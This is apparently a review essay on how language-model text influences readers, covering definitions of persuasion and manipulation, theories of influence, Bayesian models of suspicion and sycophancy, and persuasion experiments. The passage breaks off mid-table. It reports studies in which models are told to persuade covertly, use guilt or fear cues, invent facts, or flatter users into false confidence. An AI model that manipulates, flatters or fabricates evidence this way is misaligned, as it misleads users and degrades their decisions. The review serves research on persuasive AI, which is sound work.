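# How Language Model Text Influences Its Readers, and Whether Perceived Intent Matters

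## What counts as influence, and three questions about intent

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these chatbots to look things up, get advice, summarize documents or argue about politics. As a result, some change their opinions, trust the program more, or make decisions they would not otherwise have made. Researchers in political science, psychology and computer science study these changes, mostly by experiment. One open question is how much the changes depend on the words themselves and how much on what readers believe about the source and its motives.

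The program works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of human writing. In post-training, they adjust the model further to shape its behaviour, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Whoever puts the model into a product usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user.

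A persuasive slant can enter at any of these stages, even if nobody intended it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that internet text contains plenty of manipulation for a model to imitate, and that a system rewarded for approval or clicks can score well by manipulating the people who provide them. A system prompt that tells a chatbot to change the user's mind is a simpler case, because someone wrote down the aim.

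### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest term. Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, define social influence as creating, changing or reinforcing another person's thoughts, feelings or behaviour. By this definition, a text that makes a reader more certain of what she already believed has influenced her. They define persuasion more narrowly, as intentional communication that wins private acceptance without force.

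The word "intentional" is hard to apply when the speaker is a program. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who was checking the conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language, became convinced that it was sentient. Google was not trying to convince him of that. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) therefore leave intent out and define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. That definition covers Lemoine's case, but it is broad enough to also cover a correct answer about train times.

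El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count as persuasion any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This excludes coercion, which works through irresistible incentives such as threats, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. Both definitions depend on an output's likely effect on a reader, so an analyst can apply them to a transcript without settling what, if anything, the model intended. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws the contrast more simply, saying that persuasion gives people reasons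 they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Real conversations mix the two, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body.

Many philosophers also say that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists cases that are difficult to fit with this view, such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. One way to fix the view is to require only that the intent be hidden, since people may know that someone is trying to influence them without knowing why.

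Whether a text is manipulative is a separate question from whether it influences its readers. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a model a covert goal. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of replies in that condition contained such a cue, compared with 8.8 percent when the model had only the goal. Yet in these conversations the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their beliefs or agreed to act. On financial and health questions, the model told to use manipulative cues did better on some measures of belief.

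### Whose intent?

Discussions of persuasive AI conflate three questions: whether somebody gave the model an aim, whether the model has intentions of its own, and whether the reader thinks the source wants something.

An instructed aim is a goal that a developer, operator or researcher has given the model, such as changing the reader's view. The aim is set by what those people wrote, so in an experiment the researchers know it because they wrote the prompt.

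Attributed intent is the reader's belief that the source wants something from her, whether or not it does. To learn whether she believes this, researchers have to ask her. Attributed intent differs from mind attribution, which means treating the model as something that knows, wants, feels or judges. A reader can suspect a company of biasing its chatbot while regarding the chatbot itself as just a machine.

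The hard question concerns the model's own intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test that needs no access to inner states. Suppose an agent's action leads to an outcome. The agent intended that outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. To apply this test to a language model, the researchers rewrite the prompt so that the outcome has already happened and check whether the reply changes.

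GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 answered with a riddle about a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting at a tropical fruit. By the test, GPT-4 intended "banana" and did not intend "apple", so the instruction produced something that behaves like an intention.

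The same test can give strange results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the model from being helpful to being cautious. The test works only if the observer's picture of the situation matches the one the model acts on.

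Newer work on belief, a related concept, suggests the same conclusion as the banana case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a numerical degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the answers they had held back. The predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable.

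According to the philosophical view called interpretationism, a system that is predictable in this way really does have beliefs, because being well predicted as a rational believer is all there is to believing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical accounts imply that language agents, programs built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. The main disagreement is over whether the right pattern of behaviour is enough or whether the inner workings must also be of the right kind. More prediction experiments will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what successful prediction would prove.

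A study of readers can leave open whether the model has intent, because readers respond to the text and to their own beliefs about where it came from, and they cannot observe the model's inner states. The question matters more for assigning blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible replies to the case of an algorithm that discovers manipulative tactics on its own: manipulation does not require intent, the algorithm does not manipulate, it manipulates only in a looser sense, or the designers are at fault for taking too little care.

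That leaves the instructed aim and the attributed intent, and they can occur in any combination.

| | The reader sees an aim to persuade | The reader sees no such aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone told the model to change the reader's view** | An open debate with a chatbot that has instructions to persuade | Ordinary help from a chatbot that has instructions to argue covertly |
| **Nobody gave the model such an aim** | A neutral model that a reader suspects of partisanship | A summary that leans one way although nobody meant it to |

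Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the covert case in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by running such a chatbot for eight weeks. But an instruction to hide the aim does not guarantee that readers miss it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told models to get people to sign a petition without revealing that purpose. Someone may well work out that purpose after a chatbot has steered them towards one petition for seven minutes. Researchers who record only the instruction know which row of the table their case belongs in but have to guess the column.

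### How an experiment measures persuasion

In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to the persuasive text and the rest to a control condition, so the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. Any difference between them afterwards comes from the text or from chance. The control group often talks to a chatbot too, but about something harmless, so that both groups spend their time on much the same activity. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the control topic was impressions of autumn; in the petition study, topics included recycling and antibiotics.

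The meaning of a result depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group slanted information cards, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Even if the result were zero, people in both groups could have changed their minds.

Careful researchers also preregister, which means they file a dated plan of their outcomes and analyses before they analyse the data, and ideally before they collect any. This stops them from trying twenty comparisons and reporting only the one that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main effects for their first study. They noticed only afterwards that effects on attitudes and on behaviour seemed unrelated, so they preregistered that analysis for their second study and repeated it with new people.

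In an invented experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The group that talked to a persuasive chatbot averages 62 and the control group averages 54, so the persuasion effect is 8 points. Whether that is large depends partly on how much people's answers differ anyway. The standard deviation measures this spread and is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. If it is 30, the effect is 8 divided by 30, or 0.27 standard deviations. Expressing effects this way allows comparison between a 100-point scale and a five-point one, but the same 8 points would count as 0.4 standard deviations among people whose answers had a standard deviation of only 20.

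The precision of the estimate also depends on sample size. With 500 people in each of the invented groups, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about 4 to 12 points. With 50 in each, it would run from about −4 to 20, so the experimenters could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect.

For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers compare shares and report the gap in percentage points. In the first petition study, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, or about 13 extra signatures per hundred people. The same result can be reported in both units. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. When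 the researchers recoded one question as a hypothetical vote, counting neutral answers as "no", the effect was 21 percentage points. The vote figure seems much more dramatic, partly because a small step from neutral to mild support counts as a whole vote.

### Attitude, trust and action

An attitude is how far a person favours or opposes something, and trust is willingness to rely on the source. Action is what the person then does, such as signing, donating, voting or buying. Each can change without the others. Participants' trust in the platform that Velez and colleagues built rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before any of its chatbots had instructions about basic income. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality during conversations about charity. Trust and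 empathy changed, but donations did not change consistently.

Studies disagree on whether the messages that change attitudes most also change behaviour most. Across the 15 versions of the persuasive chatbot in their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Across eight strategies in the second study, the correlation was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but ranked last for signatures. In contrast, O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared effects within 317 older studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

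The older body of evidence is much larger. The correlation of 0.05 comes from only 15 data points, so it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. Still, across the same 15 conditions, the effect on attitudes correlated at 0.87 with how much participants said they had learned, so the design could detect a strong relationship. For conversations with chatbots, a change in attitude is currently weak evidence about what people will do.

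Some researchers measure none of these and instead ask people how persuasive a text seemed. That question is easy to ask, but it doesn't measure influence. As *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) notes, a reader can rate a message as very persuasive and keep her opinion. Her opinion can also change without her noticing, in which case her rating won't reflect the change.

Ratings provide some evidence of influence. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 estimates and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, calls the relationship relatively weak. A correlation of this size means that ratings account for about a sixth of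 the variation in attitudes. Even a strong correlation across readers would not show which of two texts is more persuasive. Easily persuaded readers may rate every text highly and change their opinions after each one, which would produce a correlation even if the text with the lower average rating changed more minds.

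## Theories of why a reader is moved, with or without seeing an intention

An experiment can show that a text changed its readers' opinions without showing how. Psychologists and philosophers have offered four main explanations, all older than today's chatbots. Readers may respond to the reasons in the text, to their judgement of who supplied it, to wording that triggers social habits, or to what they think a speaker meant by it. Several of these can operate in one conversation, but the explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes a text's label but not its words.

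### Reasons and facts

The simplest explanation is that the content of a text persuades the reader. She reads a claim and the reasons for it, compares them with what she already knows, and changes her opinion if the reasons look good. If this is right, the same arguments should persuade equally well under the name of a professor, a lobbyist or a chatbot, and weaker arguments should persuade less regardless of the source.

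The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in full in 1986, specifies when this should happen. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message. A reader who is motivated and able to do this takes the central route. She examines the arguments, thinks of points for and against, and forms an attitude that reflects the balance of her thoughts. A reader who is tired, distracted or indifferent takes the peripheral route and relies on a shortcut, such as the author's credentials or the sheer number of arguments. Most reading falls somewhere between these extremes. Attitudes formed through the central route should also last longer and predict behaviour better.

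Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had tested the idea in 1981 on university students, who heard a case for making final-year students pass an extra examination. Some were told that the rule might start the following year, and so affect them, while others were told that it would start in ten years. The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and their source, which was either a high-school class or a national commission on higher education. Strong arguments mattered more to students the examination could affect, and an expert source mattered more to the others. By the same logic, an "AI-written" label should matter most to readers who care little about the topic.

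The model's claim that strong arguments persuade attentive readers is partly true by construction, because researchers usually select "strong" arguments by checking in advance which ones produce favourable thoughts. Content also has to mean reasons and facts here, since presentation seems to matter less. *Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Hoeken, who concluded that individual message features, such as telling a story or describing losses instead of gains, make little difference to persuasion.

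### Judging the source

Readers cannot check most of what they read, so they have to judge whether the source knows the subject and whether it has a reason to mislead them. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues made this a research topic in the 1950s. According to Burtell and Woodside's summary, their list of what matters in a communicator includes trustworthiness, apparent intentions, affiliations and the power to offer incentives. In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to sources the students trusted or distrusted. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer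 connected it with its source.

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) deals with motive. They argued that people respond to a persuasion attempt using what they know about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion itself, including its common tactics. When a person recognizes a tactic, its meaning changes for her. For example, a shopper who recognizes flattery as a sales tactic hears a shop assistant's compliment about a coat as part of the sale. She detaches herself a little from the conversation, reconsiders what she has heard and decides how to respond.

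The same words should therefore persuade less once readers notice a motive. People who are busy or have never met the tactic should find the motive harder to notice. Friestad and Wright thought that people build up knowledge of such tactics over many years, so readers ought to be worse at spotting them in chatbots than in advertisements. But people who recognize a tactic may not resist it, just as a client may see exactly what his fitness coach is doing and be glad of it.

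In this explanation, only the intent that readers attribute to the source matters. If it is right, readers should resist a neutral chatbot that they suspect of partisanship, but not one whose covert instructions they haven't noticed.

### Social scripts

In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply social rules to machines. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) describes one of these experiments, in which participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they used a computer in another room or a paper questionnaire, much as people avoid criticizing someone to their face.

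Nass and Youngme Moon explained such results in 2000 as mindless behaviour. A few human-like cues from a machine, such as using language, taking turns or filling a role that people usually fill, trigger a learned script, which the person follows without considering whether it fits. As Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Nass and Moon distinguished this from anthropomorphism, by which they meant a deliberate belief that the machine has human characteristics. Participants typically denied that they would be polite to a computer, as one would expect if the habit does not depend on such a belief.

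People might instead be treating the machine as an extension of its programmer, a possibility Rao and colleagues raise about early studies of computer-generated irony. This explanation doesn't fit the politeness experiment well, since a programmer could read the ratings from either computer.

If scripts matter, then thanks, compliments and first-person wording should change readers' responses even when they carry no information, whether or not readers believe a chatbot has a mind. B. J. Fogg and Nass came close to testing the first part of this prediction in 1997, when they told some participants that a computer's praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work. Those participants still thought better of the interaction than people who received no praise. El-Sayed and colleagues include flattery, politeness and mimicry among the ways a language model could build rapport, but much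 of the evidence they cite comes from robots and older computers.

### Working out what a speaker means

In his 1957 article *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice compared two ways of letting Mr X know that Mr Y is too familiar with Mrs X: showing him a photograph and drawing him a picture. Mr X would learn this from the photograph even if he found it by accident. He learns it from the drawing only if he recognizes that the person who drew it meant to inform him. Grice argued that speakers' meaning works like the drawing, because a speaker intends to produce an effect in her audience by getting them to recognize that intention.

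An argument that a reader can check is like the photograph, while hints, omissions and bare assertions are more like the drawing. Grice later added that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and use that assumption to fill in what she leaves unsaid. If a language model's summary of a drug trial mentions only one side effect, a reader who makes this assumption will conclude that the others were minor, and she will be wrong if the model simply dropped them.

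Listeners have to guess a speaker's intention to recognize irony. "You eat so healthily", said to someone who has eaten fried chicken all day, is either a joke or a mistake. Rao and colleagues derived predictions from this and tested them partly with brain recordings. Readers who treat an AI companion fully as an intentional speaker should call its remark ironic as often as they would a person's. Those who treat it only partly as one should call it ironic less often, and those who do not treat it as one at all should mostly attribute the remark to misunderstanding.

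Grice's analysis seems to require a speaker who really has intentions, but a reader can take what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance without deciding whether the speaker has any. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, assuming it acts rationally. The third is the intentional stance, and a person playing against a chess program usually takes it. She assumes that the program wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen, and she can play well without deciding whether it truly wants anything. A reader can ask what a chatbot means in the same way.

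In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people are more likely to see human characteristics in things when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to understand and predict the thing, and when they want social connection. If they are right, lonely or puzzled readers should see more of a mind in the same text than other readers do.

Readers who see a mind behind a chatbot's text may find it more or less persuasive as a result. A reader who thinks the chatbot is knowledgeable will read more into its hints, while one who thinks it has an agenda will discount them. In both cases, the response should depend on what the reader believes about the chatbot's mind. That belief should make no difference if readers are following social scripts, so researchers need to measure it to tell the two explanations apart.

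### What suspicion does to a "yes"

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, describes exactly how suspicion should work. The reader compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if it were false.

Suppose she starts by giving a claim a probability of 0.5. An honest but fallible source says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After a "yes", her new probability is

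0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the source says "yes" regardless of the facts. A "yes" then has probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 if the claim is true and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51 if it is false. Her belief rises only to

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.51) = 0.63.

The source said "yes" in both cases, but suspicion removed almost half of the word's effect. The "yes" also raises the probability that the source says "yes" regardless from 0.30 to 0.44, because such a source is more likely to say it. Suspicion does not weaken an admission against the source's apparent interest. Only an honest source would say "no", so a "no" lowers her belief to 0.22 no matter how suspicious she was beforehand.

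Repetition helps a suspect source very little. Suppose a source says "yes" ten times, each time about a separate piece of evidence. A reader who knew the source was honest would end up practically certain. A suspicious reader's belief peaks at 0.67 after the third "yes" and then falls, reaching 0.56 after the tenth, because by then she is 89 percent sure that the source would have said "yes" whatever the evidence showed.

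In this calculation, the suspicion term represents the reader's judgement of the source's motive. If she can inspect the evidence herself, the term drops out and only the content matters. Politeness affects the calculation only if she infers something about the source from it, so a change in belief caused by politeness alone would support the social scripts explanation.

### Rational readers and agreeable chatbots

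Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits. A sycophantic model is harder to catch than a source that says "yes" to everything, because its answers depend on what the user has just said. Two papers from 2026 work out how sycophancy would affect a user who reasons perfectly.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who wants to know whether a claim such as "vaccines are safe" is true and initially gives it a probability of 0.5. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then draws two relevant facts, each pointing towards the truth with probability 0.6. With probability π, it reports whatever single fact will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent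 that fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The claim was true in every simulation. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure within 100 rounds that the claim was false. When she assumed the chatbot was impartial, this almost never happened at π = 0. It happened significantly more often at π = 0.1, and in half of all conversations at π = 1, where the chatbot always answers to please and her first opinion determines the outcome. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every value of π above zero. The extra damage comes from a loop in which the chatbot selects evidence to suit her opinion and that evidence strengthens it.

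Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she estimated π as the conversation went on, lowered the rate a great deal. The rate was still above the impartial level for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined at higher values because she noticed the pattern and gave the answers little weight. With both remedies, the truthful chatbot misled the informed user more often than the one that could fabricate. They suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically in selected facts than in invented ones.

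Sycophancy can mislead informed users, but it cannot make their confident errors common overall. When a user with a correct model of the chatbot is 99 percent sure of something, she will be wrong no more than about one time in a hundred, averaged over all the situations she considered possible, though sycophancy can concentrate those errors in certain situations. The much larger effect on the naive user requires her to go 100 rounds without ever questioning the chatbot's impartiality, and she has no friends, newspapers or doctors to consult. Real users fall somewhere between the two, and they do not always discount what the chatbot says when they suspect it of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy accepted or even welcomed it.

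In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) instead assume that the chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than searching for the most pleasing fact. The user mistakes these examples for independent evidence about the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that her average belief after the exchange, taken over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might get, equals her belief before it.

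An invented example shows why. A user gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.6 and its rival B 0.4. An observation has probability 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. She states A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the chatbot draws its evidence from the hypothesis she states, so it produces the observation with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Her belief in A rises to 0.8 if she sees the observation and falls to 0.3 if she does not. Her average belief afterward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, the same as her starting belief. If A were true and the evidence came from the world, the average would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

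So a population of such users learns nothing, but each user keeps receiving examples that fit her hypothesis and grows more confident in it. In the accompanying experiment, 557 people tried to discover a number rule from a chatbot's examples. With an unmodified GPT-5.1 model, 5.9 percent found the rule and average confidence rose slightly, while with random valid examples, 29.5 percent found it and confidence fell sharply. In another planned comparison, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses did not lead to significantly more discoveries than examples chosen to confirm them.

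Later models add more feedback. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) derives a threshold above which agreement amplifies the user's initial belief. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy also changes with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a model of two-way influence to real transcripts.

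### Whether manipulation requires intent

The chatbot in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues only validates what the user has just said, with no goal of convincing her that vaccines are dangerous or safe. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can manipulate anyone. The four explanations of influence do not depend on the answer, but it affects what researchers count when they measure manipulation and what regulators can prohibit.

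Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say that a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and that this implies nothing about a mind or moral status. They include intent because a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. During training, for example, a system trying random actions may once do something covert and harmful that its objective happens to reward. Calling that manipulation seems too lax. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also favours including intent, to separate chance events from a systematic pattern. Akbulut and colleagues build on the framework of El-Sayed and colleagues but define manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or diminishing a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety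 Report 2026* also refers to influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal".

Another reason to consider the intention behind words is that the same words can be innocent or manipulative, depending on why someone chose them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation.

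The main argument against requiring intent is practical. Carroll and colleagues themselves acknowledge that nobody has an agreed way to measure a system's intent or to say how much of it is enough, so intent is a poor target for anyone trying to reduce manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a philosophical definition that requires intention but drop that requirement from their own definition, which therefore also covers products that persuade although nobody designed them to.

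Klenk adds a case that would not count as manipulation under definitions that require an intent to trick people. A website owner lets software test several designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most. The winning design may trap customers in subscriptions that are tiresome to cancel, even though the owner wanted only sales and never thought about how the software would get them. Klenk therefore defines manipulation by indifference, meaning that the influence aims at some effect but its method was not chosen in order to show people reasons. The aim can be a system's function, so manipulation doesn't require a conscious planner. Klenk admits that, on this definition, generative AI may be manipulative by nature, in which case the word would no longer separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

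Other proposals are based on outcomes or on the people behind the system. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would attribute intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. If foreseeable effects alone are enough, requiring intent adds little to a test based on effects.

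These definitions lead to different conclusions about the chatbot that tells a perfectly rational user only selected truths, with no intent to trick her. By Klenk's test it manipulates her, because it picks facts to please her rather than to show her where the evidence points. By Tarsney's test its statements are deceptive if they lead her away from what she would believe under better conditions, but not if the same flattery happens to push her towards the truth. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion. Since this user has no biases to exploit, how their definition classifies the chatbot depends on whether selecting true facts misrepresents information.

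A definition based on methods and effects can still rule out accidents, because researchers can count how often a misleading pattern recurs. If a model produces the same pattern in hundreds of separate conversations, it is no accident. Researchers cannot tell from the count whether a designer planned the pattern or merely failed to check for it.

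## Experiments that vary what the model says

If a text persuades through its content, changing the content should change the effect even when the source stays the same. Researchers have tested this by telling chatbots to argue in different ways, training them to argue better, and forbidding them to use facts.

### Prompts, training and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, with 19 language models, 707 political positions and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. British adults rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. They could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The persuasion effect averaged 9.4 points across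 versions of the chatbot.

The researchers gave the model one of eight strategies at random. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced the largest effect, 10.6 points, which was 27 percent higher. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on personal stories and listening without judgement.

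Training for persuasion helped some models much more than others. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the predictor ranked highest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of Llama models, which anyone can download, and made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference. OpenAI's own post-training mattered more than either method, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computation would add 1.6 points.

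Personal data added little to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and explanation for it, and trained others using details such as age, gender and party. These methods added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages customized to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

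Both results concern background data. In a conversation, even a model without such data can read the participant's objections and answer them. This may partly explain why conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more text than a 200-word message, which may explain the difference.

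To find out why some versions persuaded better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They counted claims using GPT-4o, whose counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the eight strategies, although the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects.

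Newer models may produce more claims from the same instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model given the same persuasion prompt produced 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The figures come from separate studies, so something other than the model may explain the difference.

More claims also meant a larger share of false ones. Another model fact-checked the claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent under the strategy that emphasized facts and 78 percent under the others. Perhaps false claims are especially persuasive, or perhaps a model that has to produce many claims makes more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling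 than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Their evidence is that telling a Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Taking the facts away

A correlation between claims and persuasion doesn't show that the claims cause the persuasion. Researchers can test this more directly by randomly choosing which chatbots are forbidden to use facts.

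*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that varied what chatbots said to voters during elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). According to the news service Science in Poland, more than 1,500 people took part in Canada in the week before the vote, and the persuasive effect there fell by more than half when the chatbot could not refer to facts and data. The broadcaster Polskie Radio describes a similar pattern among more than 2,100 Polish voters.

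The results for stated votes are less consistent. In Canada, the chatbot that supported the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it used facts and by 2.5 when it did not. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between these two conditions for the chatbot that supported his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney. In Poland, the strategies, including one that left out personalization, did not differ significantly in their effect on stated votes. These tests could easily have missed a real difference, because a voter can come to like a candidate considerably more without switching to him.

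In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked more closely at what happens when a conversation lacks evidence. They asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why they believed it. A GPT-4 model then tried to talk each participant out of the theory, with instructions that varied by group.

| Instructions to the model | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
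| Rebut the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform the participant instead of persuading her | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

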